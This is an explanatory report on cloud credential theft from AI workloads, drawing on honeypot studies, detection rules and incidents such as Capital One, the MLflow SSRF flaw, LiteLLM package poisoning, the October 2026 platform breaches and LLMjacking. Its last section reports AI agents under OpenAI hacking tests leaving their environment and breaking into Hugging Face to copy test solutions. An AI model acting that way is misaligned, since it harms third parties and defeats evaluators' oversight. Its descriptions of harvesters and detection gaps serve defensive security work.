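Only 27% of the live AWS keys could list storage buckets. Some of the others may still have given access to other services, or to a bucket whose name the thief already knew. Many of the databases had names like "test" or "myfirstdatabase". But a few finds were extremely serious, including a credential that gave access to 393 gigabytes of personal information about an estimated 3.7% of the world's population.

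AWS and Google Cloud keys make up about 5% of the 221,303. The total covers many kinds of service, some of which issue keys that developers can safely publish. Truffle Security's *Research finds 12,000 Live API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data* reports 11,908 live secrets from an earlier scan of web pages. Demir and colleagues criticized that scan for not separating publishable keys from sensitive ones. Checking whether a key can log in doesn't separate them, because keys meant to be public also pass.

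Many of the 6,003 datasets contain the same leaked credentials. People build datasets by copying other datasets, and 44% of the credentials appeared in more than one. A single key that somebody had pasted into a ChatGPT conversation appeared in 1,131 datasets. Truffle Security counted each credential once, so these duplicates don't inflate the credential count.

#### How this differs from theft inside a container

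Most of the published keys have little to do with AI workloads. Their owners leaked them in code repositories, on web pages or in conversations with chatbots, and dataset builders collected them with the rest of their data. Every live AWS, Google Cloud, Azure, Docker and database credential that Ayrey could trace belonged to someone other than the publisher of the dataset. Isolating containers does not protect these keys, just as it does not protect keys left in public container images.

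The scan also misses tokens stolen from inside a container. A node's temporary credentials expire long before a dataset containing them could reach Hugging Face and Truffle Security could test them, so the scan would find almost none of them even if attackers were stealing them every day. It measures how badly people protect permanent keys, and the remedy for that is to revoke the keys. The total doesn't show a company how exposed it is to credential theft through its metadata service or by other workloads on the same node.

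### Whose clouds the surveys cover

Datadog's numbers come from organizations that use its monitoring, logging or security products, and Orca Security's come from more than 1,200 organizations on its platform. Neither group is a random sample of cloud users. A company that buys cloud-security software may be more careful than average, or may have bought it because its settings were poor. It has also had more warnings than most. Datadog's product, for instance, alerts customers to machines that don't require version 2. Startups train many models, but one with no security staff is unlikely to appear in any of these samples.

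The direction of the bias is hard to guess, but two surveys show how large it could be. In 2024, Orca Security found that 35% of AWS machines lacked version 2, while Datadog, with data from the same year, found that 68% didn't require it. The samples are too large for random error to explain the gap. The two companies have different customers and may have defined the setting differently, and neither figure can be taken to represent all of AWS. Changes within one vendor's series are more reliable, since its methods and type of customer probably shift less from year to year, though a growing vendor may be surveying rather different companies by the end of the series.

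These vendors also sell fixes for the weaknesses they report, so they have a reason to lead with the largest percentage, which is usually the share of organizations with at least one bad setting. The underlying counts can still be accurate, and Datadog in particular publishes its definitions in enough detail for readers to see what each one leaves out.

### From a bad setting to somebody else's data

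An attack works only if the attacker can run code in a pod, the pod can obtain a credential, and the credential gives access to something valuable. The surveys measure these conditions separately and in different samples.

Many cloud workloads have vulnerabilities that an outsider might exploit. Tenable found a critical vulnerability in 70% of cloud workloads with AI software, compared with 50% of those without it. Datadog found that the median cloud workload had 4 high or critical vulnerabilities in February 2026 and 16 in November. The increase followed the release of AI models that are good at finding flaws, so much of it probably reflects old flaws that researchers have only now discovered. Even a critical vulnerability may be in a part of the software that outsiders can't reach, though a tenant of an AI service can get that far without exploiting any flaw.

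None of the surveys here measures how many AI pods can obtain a credential that opens another tenant's data, which is the figure that matters most to such a tenant. They don't count pods or record whether the pods on a node belong to different customers. Scans for inference servers left open to the internet don't provide the figure either, because they count ways to get in from outside.

The surveys count each organization that rents from AWS, Google or Microsoft as one unit, which is part of the difficulty. In most of these organizations, every pod belongs to the same company, so a pod that steals its node's credentials gets that company's own data. Boundaries between tenants exist inside the accounts of a much smaller group, the companies that run AI services for others. Hugging Face would count as one organization in Datadog's sample, the same as a firm with one notebook, although one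 bad node role at Hugging Face could expose many customers.

The operator of a shared AI service could measure the missing number. It would have to run a harmless test pod with an ordinary customer's permissions on each type of node, record which credentials the pod could obtain, check what each one gave access to, and count how many customers' pods ran on that type of node. A security vendor that only reads settings can't do this, because the settings don't show which internal services will answer a request from a customer's pod. At SAP AI Core, Wiz's researchers reached other customers' keys through internal services that answered such requests.

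## What decoy servers and runtime logs show

Surveys of cloud settings show what an attacker could take, but not whether anyone is trying to. To find out, researchers set up decoy servers and record what visitors do, and cloud companies study the logs of their customers' machines.

A decoy of this kind is called a honeypot. It has no real use, so every visit is at least a little suspicious, although many visitors are only companies and researchers cataloging the internet. The operator can run a real AI server, which is convincing, but an intruder could take it over and use it to attack other people. A program that imitates one is safer but easier to recognize as a decoy.

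### Fourteen imitation AI services

*InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026) describes a single honeypot server that imitated 14 services. Nine were programs that people run on their own machines, including Ollama (which runs language models), Jupyter (which runs notebooks) and LiteLLM (a gateway that forwards requests to many companies' models). The other five were commercial interfaces such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's. The server answered every request with prepared replies. It never ran a model or a visitor's code, and a firewall rule stopped it from opening connections to other machines.

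Over eight weeks between May and July 2026, InferD received 24,192 requests from 2,342 addresses in 61 countries. Most visitors seemed to be surveying what was available. About 71% of the addresses sent only one request, and 64% of all requests were for either the list of models or the front page.

Three addresses sent the imitation LiteLLM server a total of 601 requests, each carrying a program that harvests cloud credentials. LiteLLM has a feature for testing whether an outside tool works, and a real server would start whatever program the request specified. The 601 requests were 2.5% of the traffic, but the three addresses were only about one in 780 of the visitors, so the attempts appear much more common when measured by requests than by visitors.

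Hammouchi and Lenzini decoded the program without running it. It was designed to read the environment variables of every process on the machine, looking for about 80 variable names commonly used for keys, and then to search configuration files and mounted secrets. Next it would request credentials from the metadata service and use them to open the cloud services where companies store passwords. A second version, which arrived three days later, could also query Azure's metadata service and use the pod's service-account token to explore the Kubernetes cluster.

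The program could use version 2 of AWS's metadata service and would fall back to version 1 if necessary, so requiring version 2 would not have stopped it. It was also designed to return the stolen credentials in the reply to the attacker's own request. A company that watched only for unexpected outgoing connections would have missed the theft.

Visits from three addresses to one server can't show how often this happens elsewhere. All three used the same unusual software label, which suggests a shared tool, but Hammouchi and Lenzini don't conclude that one person was behind them. The finding establishes that somebody had built a credential harvester suited to AI servers in the cloud, was sending it to strangers' machines and was still improving it. It is unknown whether the harvester ever worked on a real server.

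InferD also contained planted credentials, which would have revealed a theft if anyone had later tried them on its imitation services, but nobody did. This is weak evidence that thieves weren't interested, because Hammouchi and Lenzini had not spread the keys in places where thieves look for them. A skilled visitor could also have recognized the decoy by asking it a question that needed real reasoning, and left.

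Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026), in *OllamaDrama*, ran a larger experiment with a similar result. They put four imitation Ollama servers on a commercial cloud and a university network for 84 days, ending on September 20, 2026, and recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 addresses. About 79% of the interactions requested information about the models or the service. Some visitors abused the function that downloads models. In 55 requests, they gave a file path instead of a model's name, including paths to cloud credentials and private keys. In ten others, they gave an internal address, which in at least one case was the address of the metadata service. Together, these requests made up about 0.02% of the interactions.

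The requests for internal addresses were attempts at server-side request forgery. Unlike InferD's harvester, they would probably have failed on an AWS machine that required version 2, because the visitor controlled little of the request besides its target address. Elzer and colleagues also found that 65% of the visiting IP addresses contacted only one of the four decoys, which suggests that a single server like InferD misses many of the people scanning for AI services.

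### How many real servers visitors could find

In *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, Hou, Han and colleagues (2025) counted 320,102 publicly reachable language-model services as of April 20, 2025. They used FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected machines, to look for 15 kinds of software. Hammouchi and Lenzini cite this total, which includes chat interfaces and 24,531 Jupyter notebooks, which are general programming tools.

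A reachable service may still require a login. Hou and colleagues sent requests without login credentials to a random sample of the services running each of 13 programs. The last column below multiplies each sample's rate by the total number of services found running that program.

| Software | Services found | Share of sample that answered without a login | Estimated number answering |
|---|---|---|---|
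| Ollama | 155,423 | 80% | 125,000 |
| Open WebUI, a chat interface | 37,242 | 0.5% | 200 |
| Jupyter Notebook | 24,531 | 14% | 3,400 |
| ComfyUI, an image-generation tool | 15,219 | 11% | 1,700 |
| vLLM, a program for serving models | 6,077 | 2.8% | 170 |

The estimate for all 13 programs is about 133,000 services. Ollama, which has no built-in login, accounts for 94% of them, so the finding is mostly about Ollama.

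Counts of Ollama servers alone vary widely. Censys' *Ollama Drama* identified 10,600 with high confidence. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with Censys, found 175,108 over 293 days, but it saw 36% of them only once and described a persistent core of 23,000. A count accumulated over most of a year will be much larger than the number online on any given day. Hou and colleagues also counted services instead of machines, and two addresses hosted 6,206 services under one domain name. Some of the entries may be other people's honeypots.

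None of these figures measures how many cloud credentials were exposed. In one of its classifications, SentinelLABS placed 56% of the Ollama servers on telecom networks, which include home internet connections, and a home computer has no metadata service to query.

### Eighty-six seconds in an Azure cluster

Honeypots record attempts, but *Breached in 86 seconds* (Sharma and Sedai, March 2026) describes what appears to have been a successful theft. The two Microsoft researchers reconstructed it from the logs of Azure's managed Kubernetes service. A malicious software package arrived in an inference pod, and 86 seconds later identity credentials left the cluster. According to the researchers, the attacker did not exploit a cataloged software flaw or escape from the container.

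They don't name the victim or the package, say when the theft happened, or explain what the credentials gave access to and whether anyone used them. Microsoft's summary of an accompanying video doesn't include these details either. The delivery method is also unclear, because the article begins with a package installed in a running pod but later describes attackers altering a model file that a company's own release system then deploys. The article doesn't make clear whether these are the same case, or whether the theft happened to a customer or was a demonstration.

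The 86-second figure is a single measurement by a company that sells monitoring, and outsiders can't check it. It is plausible, though, because a program needs only a few requests to obtain a credential and send it away.

At that speed, an alert may well come too late to prevent the theft. Elastic, which sells search and security software, has a detection rule called *Kubernetes Pod Exec Cloud Instance Metadata Access* that runs every five minutes. Even if the first second of a theft were enough to trigger a rule on that schedule, the rule would have only about a 29% chance (86 seconds out of 300) of running before the credentials left. A late alert is still useful because the thief needs time to use the credentials, and the victim may be able to cut off access.

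### Why theft looks like ordinary use

In most production systems, a program that installs new software while running is worth investigating, but AI workloads do this constantly. Frameworks download packages at startup, notebooks rebuild their environments, and inference servers update themselves. Sharma and Sedai report that such installations happen thousands of times a day across production machine-learning clusters, and that security teams have learned to ignore them.

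Metadata requests are just as routine, because pods must keep renewing their temporary credentials. Sharma and Sedai found that attackers' requests went to the same address with the same headers as legitimate ones. A malicious package can also use the cloud provider's library to make the request.

The rarity of theft makes this much worse. Suppose a company's pods make one million legitimate metadata requests a day and ten malicious ones. A detection rule catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the legitimate ones. Each day it produces 9.9 true alarms on average and 1,000 false ones, so just under 1% of its alarms are real. At ten minutes per alarm, the company would need about 21 analysts working eight-hour days to review them all.

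Making the rule more sensitive would hardly help.

| Rule | False alarms a day | True alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 1,000 | 9.9 | 1% |
| Catches 100%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 0.01% | 100 | 9.9 | 9% |
| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 0.001% | 10 | 9.9 | 50% |

The calculation treats every request as a separate case, which is somewhat too pessimistic. If 20 badly configured programs cause all 1,000 false alarms, an analyst can investigate each program once and exclude it from the rule. But the rule will then also miss a thief who works through one of those programs.

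### Which programs and pods should ask

Wiz's *IMDS Abused* describes how the company recorded which programs regularly request metadata across its customers' clouds, then looked for rare exceptions that requested sensitive information. These included two real attacks. In one, an attacker submitted a document that made pandoc, a document converter, request the machine's role information, but the request failed because the machine required version 2 of the metadata service. The other attack used ClickHouse, a database, on a machine whose credentials had too few permissions to do much damage.

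Commercial detection tools apply the same idea. Palo Alto Networks' *Unusual cloud Instance Metadata Service (IMDS) access* (2026) describes an alert that uses a 30-day learning period to establish which programs normally make these requests, then reports any new program that makes one. The company rates the alert only as "Informational", presumably because so many of the reported programs are harmless. Elastic's *Unusual Instance Metadata Service (IMDS) API Request* watches general-purpose tools, including Python, while its *Suspicious Instance Metadata Service (IMDS) API Request* has exceptions for code editors such as VS Code and Cursor.

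This works well for pandoc but poorly for a typical AI pod, where the model server, the training script and the storage library are all likely to be Python. A malicious package can run inside the same Python process as the model, so a rule that checks only the program's name can't tell the two apart.

Knowing what each pod is for is more useful. Elastic advises anyone investigating an alert from its Kubernetes rule to check whether the container should ever contact the metadata service. A pod that already has its data and needs nothing from the cloud should not, so even one request from it is worth investigating. Suppose that five of the ten malicious requests in the earlier example come from such pods, and that badly written startup scripts in those pods make another 20 requests a day by mistake. Alerting on every request from these pods would produce 25 alarms a day, five of them real.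 It would miss the other five malicious requests, which come from pods with a legitimate reason to contact the service. Many inference pods use a cloud identity and so belong to this second group, where theft is harder to detect.

What a rule can detect also depends on the log it uses. Elastic's Kubernetes rule uses the API server's record of people opening command sessions in pods. It would catch an intruder who opened a session and typed a metadata request, and would occasionally flag an engineer fixing a fault. It would not catch a malicious package, because code already running in a pod doesn't go through the API server to reach the metadata service. Detecting the package's requests requires monitoring on the node or in the pod. According to Microsoft's *Alerts for containers*, its Defender product monitors both the API server and the running workloads.

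The API server's log is more useful after the theft, when the thief tries a stolen Kubernetes token. Microsoft tracks what each service account normally does and raises an alert when, for example, one that has never needed the cluster's secrets tries to read them. Idle identities should be particularly easy to monitor this way, because any request from one would depart from its normal behavior. Sharma and Sedai report that 51% of the workload identities Microsoft observed were completely inactive.

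### A credential used in the wrong place

A cloud provider can also check where a credential is used, regardless of how a program obtained it. Credentials issued to a machine should normally be used only on that machine, so this test produces far fewer false alarms than one based on metadata requests.

Amazon's threat-detection service, GuardDuty, raises an alert when someone uses a virtual machine's credentials from outside AWS or from a different customer's AWS account, according to AWS's *GuardDuty IAM finding types*. AWS added the second alert in January 2022, acknowledging that a thief could previously avoid detection by using the stolen credentials on a machine rented from AWS (AWS, 2022).

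Some legitimate activity sets off the alerts, such as when a company routes its cloud traffic through its own offices or a central account, or when an engineer copies a machine's credentials to a laptop to run a test. If activity from an outside address continues, GuardDuty starts to treat it as expected and stops reporting it. This reduces false alarms, but a company that overlooks the first alerts about a real thief may not get any more.

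The check has a larger gap for shared AI services. It compares accounts, and every customer's pod on a shared node runs inside the provider's account. If a malicious tenant takes the node's credentials and uses them from the same pod, the requests come from the account AWS expects. The check also doesn't cover customers' long-lived keys. GuardDuty has other alerts that compare a request with the usual behavior of the person or program making it, including its location, but these depend on that behavior being regular.

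### Tenants and missing logs

Visitors found the honeypots by scanning the internet or by using a search engine that scans it. A tenant of an AI service is already inside the service, so Wiz's researchers could have taken over SAP AI Core without contacting a public decoy. Hammouchi and Lenzini acknowledge that InferD can't observe activity inside a victim's network.

An operator could put decoys there instead, such as an unused key in a node's files or a fake internal database. No legitimate program would have a reason to touch them, so nearly every alarm would be worth investigating. None of the honeypot studies did this, and they provide no estimate of how often tenants try to steal from one another.

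Logs contain only what the operator chose to collect. GuardDuty's location check uses records of administrative actions and, if the customer has turned on the relevant option, records of individual requests to S3. Without the S3 records, it may have no trace of a thief who only downloads files. InferD flagged attempts to run code on its imitation Jupyter server but did not save the code, so Hammouchi and Lenzini could not tell whether those visitors also wanted credentials. A tool that learns what is normal can also learn to accept a theft as normal if the thief is already at work during the 30 days of training.

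## Reported thefts from cloud and AI platforms

Decoys mostly record attempts, so evidence of successful theft comes from court records, company disclosures and investigators' reports, which cover only the thefts that somebody noticed. In the best-documented case, which did not involve AI, an intruder in 2019 used credentials belonging to a cloud machine at Capital One, an American bank, to copy data about roughly 106 million people.

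### Capital One

The intruder, Paige Thompson, had once worked as an engineer on Amazon's S3 storage service. According to *USA v. Thompson* (2025), the Ninth Circuit appeals ruling on her sentence, she used a script to scan millions of AWS internet addresses for weaknesses. When she found a vulnerable system, she requested its security credentials and saved them on her own computer.

Martini (2019), in *Complaint for Violation of 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(2)*, explained the attack on Capital One to the court on behalf of the FBI. A misconfigured firewall let outside commands reach one of the bank's servers. A file that Thompson had posted on the code-sharing site GitHub contained three of these commands:

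1. The first obtained credentials for a role whose name ended in "WAF-Role" (a WAF is a web application firewall, which filters requests to a website).
2. The second used the role to list the bank's storage buckets. The file named more than 700.
3. The third copied data from the buckets that the role could read.

Capital One tried the commands and found that they worked.

An AWS machine normally gets its role's credentials from the metadata service, though Martini does not mention it. CRN's *Senators Urge FTC Probe On ‘Defective’ AWS Cloud Services* reports that AWS's security chief, Stephen Schmidt, told a US senator in August 2019 that AWS believed the intruder had used server-side request forgery.

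A jury convicted Thompson in 2022, so the data theft is certain. Capital One says it affected about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada. Most of the data came from credit card applications, and it included about 140,000 US Social Security numbers and a million Canadian Social Insurance numbers. The data may have been misused later, but the US government told the bank that it had no evidence of fraud and believed it had recovered all the data.

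According to the Ninth Circuit, Thompson obtained credentials from at least 200 organizations, including Capital One, and data from at least 30. If those minimums are close to the true numbers, about 15% of the organizations that lost credentials also lost data. Some of the other credentials presumably had too few permissions to read data, and Thompson may not have tried them all.

Capital One's logs show that on March 22, 2019, the firewall's role listed storage buckets several times, which it did not normally do. The requests came from addresses that Martini believed belonged to the anonymity network Tor. This was a strong clue, but Capital One did not learn of the theft until 117 days later, when a stranger emailed to say that some of its data appeared to have leaked.

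#### Who was to blame

Schmidt wrote that request forgery "was not the primary factor". He blamed the misconfigured firewall and permissions that were "likely broader than intended", both of which were Capital One's responsibility. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Ron Wyden replied that Amazon shared the blame, because Google had protected its customers against forged requests since 2013 and Microsoft since 2017. The bank's regulator, the OCC, fined Capital One $80 million and found that the bank had moved important systems to the cloud without first setting up an effective way to assess the risks (OCC, 2020).

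The senators had a good point about the design, because only AWS could change how the metadata service answered requests for all its customers. It is less certain that a safer design would have protected Capital One. If the firewall only relayed Thompson's requests, version 2 of the metadata service would very probably have stopped them, since such firewalls rarely pass on PUT requests. But Martini wrote that the server executed the commands, and a program running on the server could easily have obtained a version 2 token. AWS similarly argued that the intruder could have used other methods.

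#### What AWS changed

AWS introduced version 2 on November 19, 2019, four months after Capital One discovered the theft. AWS did not name the bank when it explained the new version, but the first weakness it discussed in detail was a misconfigured web application firewall. Schmidt had also promised that AWS would scan the internet for customers' misconfigured firewalls, according to SecureWorld.

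AWS was much slower to change its defaults. In 2019, it still called version 1 "fully secure" and left it switched on. Machines launched through the quick-start menu of AWS's web console did not require version 2 until November 2023 (AWS, 2023). In March 2024, AWS let customers make version 2 the default for all new machines in an account (AWS, 2024). Customers can now also block the launch of any machine that accepts version 1, but existing machines with version 1 keep it, according to AWS's *Transition to using Instance Metadata Service Version 2*. That helps explain why Datadog found in 2024 that most machines still accepted version 1, five years after the Capital One theft.

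### Forged requests through MLflow

In August 2026, attackers used forged requests against MLflow, an open-source program for tracking training runs and managing models. The flaw, CVE-2026-64849, was in its webhooks, which are addresses that a program notifies of events such as the arrival of a new model version. MLflow's server could test a webhook by sending it a request and showing the user the reply. By default, anyone who could reach the server could run this test without logging in, according to SecurityWeek's *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft*.

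MLflow's developers added a check on the webhook's address in version 3.10.0 to block forged requests. The CVE Program's *MLflow* (2026), the official record of the flaw, describes two gaps in that check. The server checked only the original address and then followed any redirect, so an attacker could supply an acceptable public address that redirected the server to the metadata service. The server also looked up the address's name again after the check, so an attacker who controlled the name could point it to a public machine during the check and to an internal one a moment later. In both cases, the server returned the reply to the attacker.

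The CVE Program published the record on August 17. Two days later, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to use. The security company watchTowr told SecurityWeek that attacks began within hours of the flaw's "CVE assignment". The company probably meant the publication of the record, since the number had been reserved on July 20. If it meant the earlier date, attacks began about four weeks before the public warning.

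CISA's listing confirms that attackers exploited MLflow. watchTowr, which sells protection for systems exposed to the internet, makes the more specific claim that they took cloud credentials and other secrets. This is very plausible, because the flaw lets an attacker query a metadata service and read the response. But neither organization named a victim or counted the stolen credentials. MLflow's 60 million monthly downloads can't be used to estimate either number, because one company's automated systems can download the program hundreds of times without ever exposing a server.

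An attacker probably could not have stolen credentials from an AWS machine that required version 2 of the instance metadata service. Version 2 requires a PUT request and a special header, and nothing in the official record suggests that an attacker could make MLflow send them. MLflow 3.15.0 fixes the flaw.

### Credentials taken from inside pods

Other intruders ran their own code in pods. On December 3, 2025, developers disclosed React2Shell, a flaw in a widely used web framework that let outsiders run programs on a server. Unit 42 reports that attackers were using it against cloud systems between December 5 and 7. In multiple cases, they took cloud credentials from environment variables and metadata services, then used them to move from the Kubernetes cluster into the victim's wider cloud account. Unit 42 doesn't name these victims, but its account, unlike the decoys, provides evidence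 that thieves have used this route against real companies and that the credentials worked.

In mid-2025, attackers used a stolen service-account token to help steal millions in cryptocurrency from an exchange. The attackers, whom Unit 42 connects to a North Korean state group, tricked a developer and took control of the developer's computer. They then used the developer's logged-in cloud session, which had broad permissions, to start a malicious pod in the production cluster. Through the pod, they obtained the token of a powerful service account that the exchange used for automated software releases. With this token they read the cluster's secrets, hid a backdoor in another pod, and reached the financial systems from which they stole the cryptocurrency.

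Neither case involved an AI service, but inference pods hold the same kinds of tokens and environment variables. A pod's token is usually far less powerful than the one at the exchange.

Unit 42 also reports suspicious activity "related to potential service account token theft" in 22% of cloud environments in 2025. This figure is the share of environments with alerts and doesn't show how many had an actual theft.

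### Malicious packages

An attacker who poisons a software package does not need to find a flaw, because the victim installs the package. The 86-second theft that Microsoft's researchers reconstructed began with a poisoned package.

Shai-Hulud is a family of self-spreading programs that first appeared in September 2025 in npm, the main public collection of JavaScript packages. The original version searched infected machines for GitHub and npm tokens and for keys to AWS, Google Cloud and Azure. It posted the stolen credentials to public GitHub repositories. It also used stolen npm tokens to publish infected versions of the victims' own packages, so each theft could lead to more.

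In March 2026, attackers published poisoned versions of the LiteLLM gateway. The malicious code collected environment variables, cloud credentials, Kubernetes configuration files and private keys for logging in to remote machines. LiteLLM was a well-chosen target because a gateway to several model providers usually needs a key for each.

Attackers can also break into a LiteLLM server that a company has left exposed to the internet, whether or not its package is genuine, so replacing a poisoned package would not prevent these break-ins. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes intruders who exploited such servers, stole credentials and mined cryptocurrency.

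Some of this malware adapts to its environment. Unit 42 describes a worm by the group TeamPCP that checks whether it is inside a Kubernetes cluster. If so, it downloads a second program, which collects the cluster's credentials and uses the API server to find out what else is in the cluster. Another framework, VoidLink, collects service-account tokens, environment variables and cloud metadata, and can work across AWS, Google Cloud and Azure.

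Exposure is particularly easy to confuse with theft when malicious packages are involved. A company that ran a poisoned version has to assume that the attacker copied every credential within reach, and should replace them all. This does not mean that anyone used the credentials, and many more companies install such a package than lose data because of it.

### The October 2026 breaches

In October 2026, a series of companies that host AI applications or provide tools for AI developers disclosed break-ins. Writing for Wiz, Read and McCarthy (2026) counted at least nine by October 30 in *"Black October" for AI Developer Platforms* and added three more in the next few days. These companies are attractive targets because their customers store keys with them, usually as environment variables. The public reports describe intruders searching for those variables, especially ones that gave access to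 AI models.

| Platform | Date listed by Wiz | Entry route disclosed | Specific exposure or loss reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks AI | October 6 | Access to a credential | None listed |
| Andromeda | October 9 | None | None listed |
| Zeabur | October 14 | Access to a credential | None listed |
| Lightning AI | October 15 | Access to a credential | None listed |
| OpenCode | October 16–17 | A "legacy system" | API keys; customers reported unauthorized bills |
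| Railway | October 20 | Escalation of privileges in its build system | Alleged theft of cryptocurrency using stored keys |
| Warp | October 23 | Software or service from an outside vendor | Logs of AI agents and data on product use |
| CommandCode | October 28 | None | None listed |
| Northflank | October 30 | None | None listed |
| Brev, owned by NVIDIA | October 4–20 | None | Possibly keys for logging in to customers' machines; no evidence of misuse |
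| Chainstack | October 29–31 | None | None listed |
| Trigger.dev | November 1 | None | None listed |

Six of the 12 had disclosed an entry route, but most of these explanations give little detail. "Access to a credential" means that the intruder had a working key or password, which could have come from a metadata service, a poisoned package or an employee's laptop. Zeabur published a full account, and Railway published a preliminary one. Zeabur also announced that it would close because of the incident. The other six had not disclosed a route, partly because of timing, since four of them are dated October 28 or later in the list.

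A campaign related to Shai-Hulud had previously hit Lightning AI, and the company attributed the October breach to a stolen credential. The campaign could easily have led to the breach, but Read and McCarthy do not claim that it did.

The incident Railway described is the closest to what Wiz demonstrated at Hugging Face, where researchers used the image-building stage to reach other customers' images. A platform's build system runs code that customers supply, so the intruder at Railway may have been an ordinary customer who reached other customers' secrets. Railway's brief description is consistent with this but doesn't establish it.

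The number of attackers is also unclear. Fireworks AI, OpenCode and Warp reported signs of an "agent swarm" (many AI agents working together), and Andromeda described an "industry-wide attack". But Read and McCarthy found no single vulnerability or supplier that connected the incidents. Several groups with similar tools and the same interest in AI keys could have produced a similar pattern.

### What thieves do with the access

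The older uses of stolen cloud credentials are copying data and running computers at the victim's expense, and Thompson did both. She created virtual machines in her victims' AWS accounts to mine cryptocurrency for herself, which the victims were billed for, and deleted the evidence from their logs. The Ninth Circuit put the total damage from her crimes, including the data thefts, at at least $40 million.

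Stolen access to AI models is easier to turn into money than other stolen cloud access. The model is already running and many people want to use it cheaply, so a thief doesn't have to set up machines or find a buyer for personal data. Security companies call this kind of theft LLMjacking (LLM stands for large language model). Brokers buy and resell the access, and Read and McCarthy argue that this market is encouraging more people to steal credentials. Some of the demand may come from developers who want to train their own models on the answers of a better one, which is called distillation. OpenCode and CommandCode both blamed their breaches on distillation.

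Google Threat Intelligence Group and Mandiant's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (November 2026) reports that victims faced fraudulent cloud charges in the hundreds of thousands and that model credentials are sold on underground markets.

#### From a stolen key to 800,000 requests

Wiz tracked two stolen keys that gave access to models on Amazon's Bedrock service. Both belonged to business customers of one of the breached platforms, which Wiz does not name. Within 30 minutes of the reported theft, somebody used each key to send a single request from a home internet address. The requests were part of a one-minute sweep that tested keys from several organizations. Whoever sent them first tried Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and, when that failed, Claude Opus 5.5, which worked.

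For the next few days, each key was used for only 14 to 120 unauthorized requests a day. The requests on the two keys came about a minute apart, which suggests that one automated job was checking whether the keys still worked.

On the fourth day, the thief sent one request to each of many models to see which were available on the first key. A few hours later, a script looked up the account's limits on model use and virtual machines. Heavy use began 22 seconds after that. Over 30 hours, the thief made about 800,000 requests, roughly seven a second, and about 90% succeeded. The key's permissions let the thief spread requests across AWS's regions, so the service rejected only about 6% for exceeding its rate limits. The heavy use stopped when somebody dealt with the stolen key.

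The owner had more than four days to act between the first test and the expensive part of the theft. One request from a home internet connection is weak evidence of theft, but this key had previously been used mostly from the platform's own machines, so a rule based on location could have flagged the first test. A rule based on unusual volume would not have flagged anything until the number of requests jumped.

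This is the strongest evidence from October of what happened after the break-ins, because Wiz saw the requests and traced the keys to a breached platform. The other reports of losses come from social media and include the alleged theft of about $371,000 in cryptocurrency using keys stored at Railway, and bills of hundreds to thousands of dollars for OpenCode's customers. These reports may well be accurate, but nobody has published comparable evidence for them.

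#### METR's stolen API key

In March 2026, a thief used an API key stolen from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, to consume about $600,000 worth of model use, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Consume AI Credits Worth About $600,000* (2026). The key, a long-lived secret that a model provider issues to a customer, gave access to publicly available models. It was not a temporary cloud credential from a metadata service, and the thief did not have to escape from a container.

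A METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal AWS machine. The page for controlling them was meant to require a Google login, but a flaw in its code, which the researcher had written with AI, silently turned the login off, so anyone on the internet could use the page for several days. METR suspects that the thief found it by searching newly registered websites for names that suggested AI agents. The thief asked one of the agents for its key, then added their own login key to the machine so that they could return.

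The thief used the API key for three weeks, spending an average of nearly $29,000 a day. METR didn't notice immediately because its own experiments use models heavily and it had set no spending limit. The model provider had donated the credits, so METR lost research capacity but did not have to pay the bill. METR has since added spending alerts where it can.

METR also disclosed a second incident, in which it found an exposure but no theft. In May 2026, attackers used AI agents to probe its public systems. Around the same time, METR had accidentally left open a way to query a database containing unpublished data, including sensitive information about models. The attackers probed this route in passing, but METR found no sign that they discovered the flaw or read anything private. An independent researcher reported the flaw.

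### What incident reports leave out

One reliable report is enough to show that a route works outside the laboratory. The Capital One case showed this for credentials that an outsider took through a misconfigured firewall, and Unit 42's cases showed it for credentials taken from inside pods. Reports are much less useful for estimating how often thieves use each route, because many thefts never become public.

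Victims often learn of a theft from somebody else, as Capital One did from a stranger's email, and cloud providers may not know about it either. In August 2019, Schmidt said AWS was unaware of any other "noteworthy" compromises of this kind, though he said customers might not have reported "small numbers" of them, according to CIO Dive. But Thompson alone had taken credentials from at least 200 organizations.

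Some thefts are also easier to notice than others. A thief who runs models or mines cryptocurrency runs up a bill, whereas one who copies files may leave traces only in a log that nobody reads. Suppose thieves use 100 stolen credentials to run models and another 100 to copy data. If the owners discover 60 of the first group and 10 of the second, 60 of the 70 known thefts will involve models. The current attention to LLMjacking probably reflects a real increase, but some of it may be because LLMjacking is easier to notice.

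A company facing a regulator's fine and a class action, as Capital One did, has good reason to describe only what it can prove and to be vague about its own mistakes. Outsiders usually can't tell whether "no evidence of misuse" means that investigators checked complete logs and found nothing, or that they had hardly any logs to check.

Early figures can also change. In its July 2019 complaint, the FBI cited about 120,000 Social Security numbers. Capital One counted about 140,000, and in January 2021 it identified about 4,700 more people whose numbers Thompson had taken. The reports from October 2026 are only weeks old, and most of the companies are still investigating.

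## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability, and the agents had left their test environment. Hugging Face believes they broke in to copy the test's solutions, according to a summary that Schneier (2026) quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. Two years earlier, Wiz's researchers had obtained a node's credentials at Hugging Face.

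Hugging Face published the first account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on July 16. On July 27 it released a far more detailed one, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), which describes the company's own configuration mistakes, a kind of detail victims rarely disclose. OpenAI published a technical report in August.

Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions the agents took between July 9 and 13. The agents were inside its systems for roughly two and a half days of that time, according to the timeline extracts in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. They took 4,914 actions on July 9 and 10, before they had entered a production pod, and 12,699 over the next three days, according to daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

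### A dataset that exposed a pod's secrets

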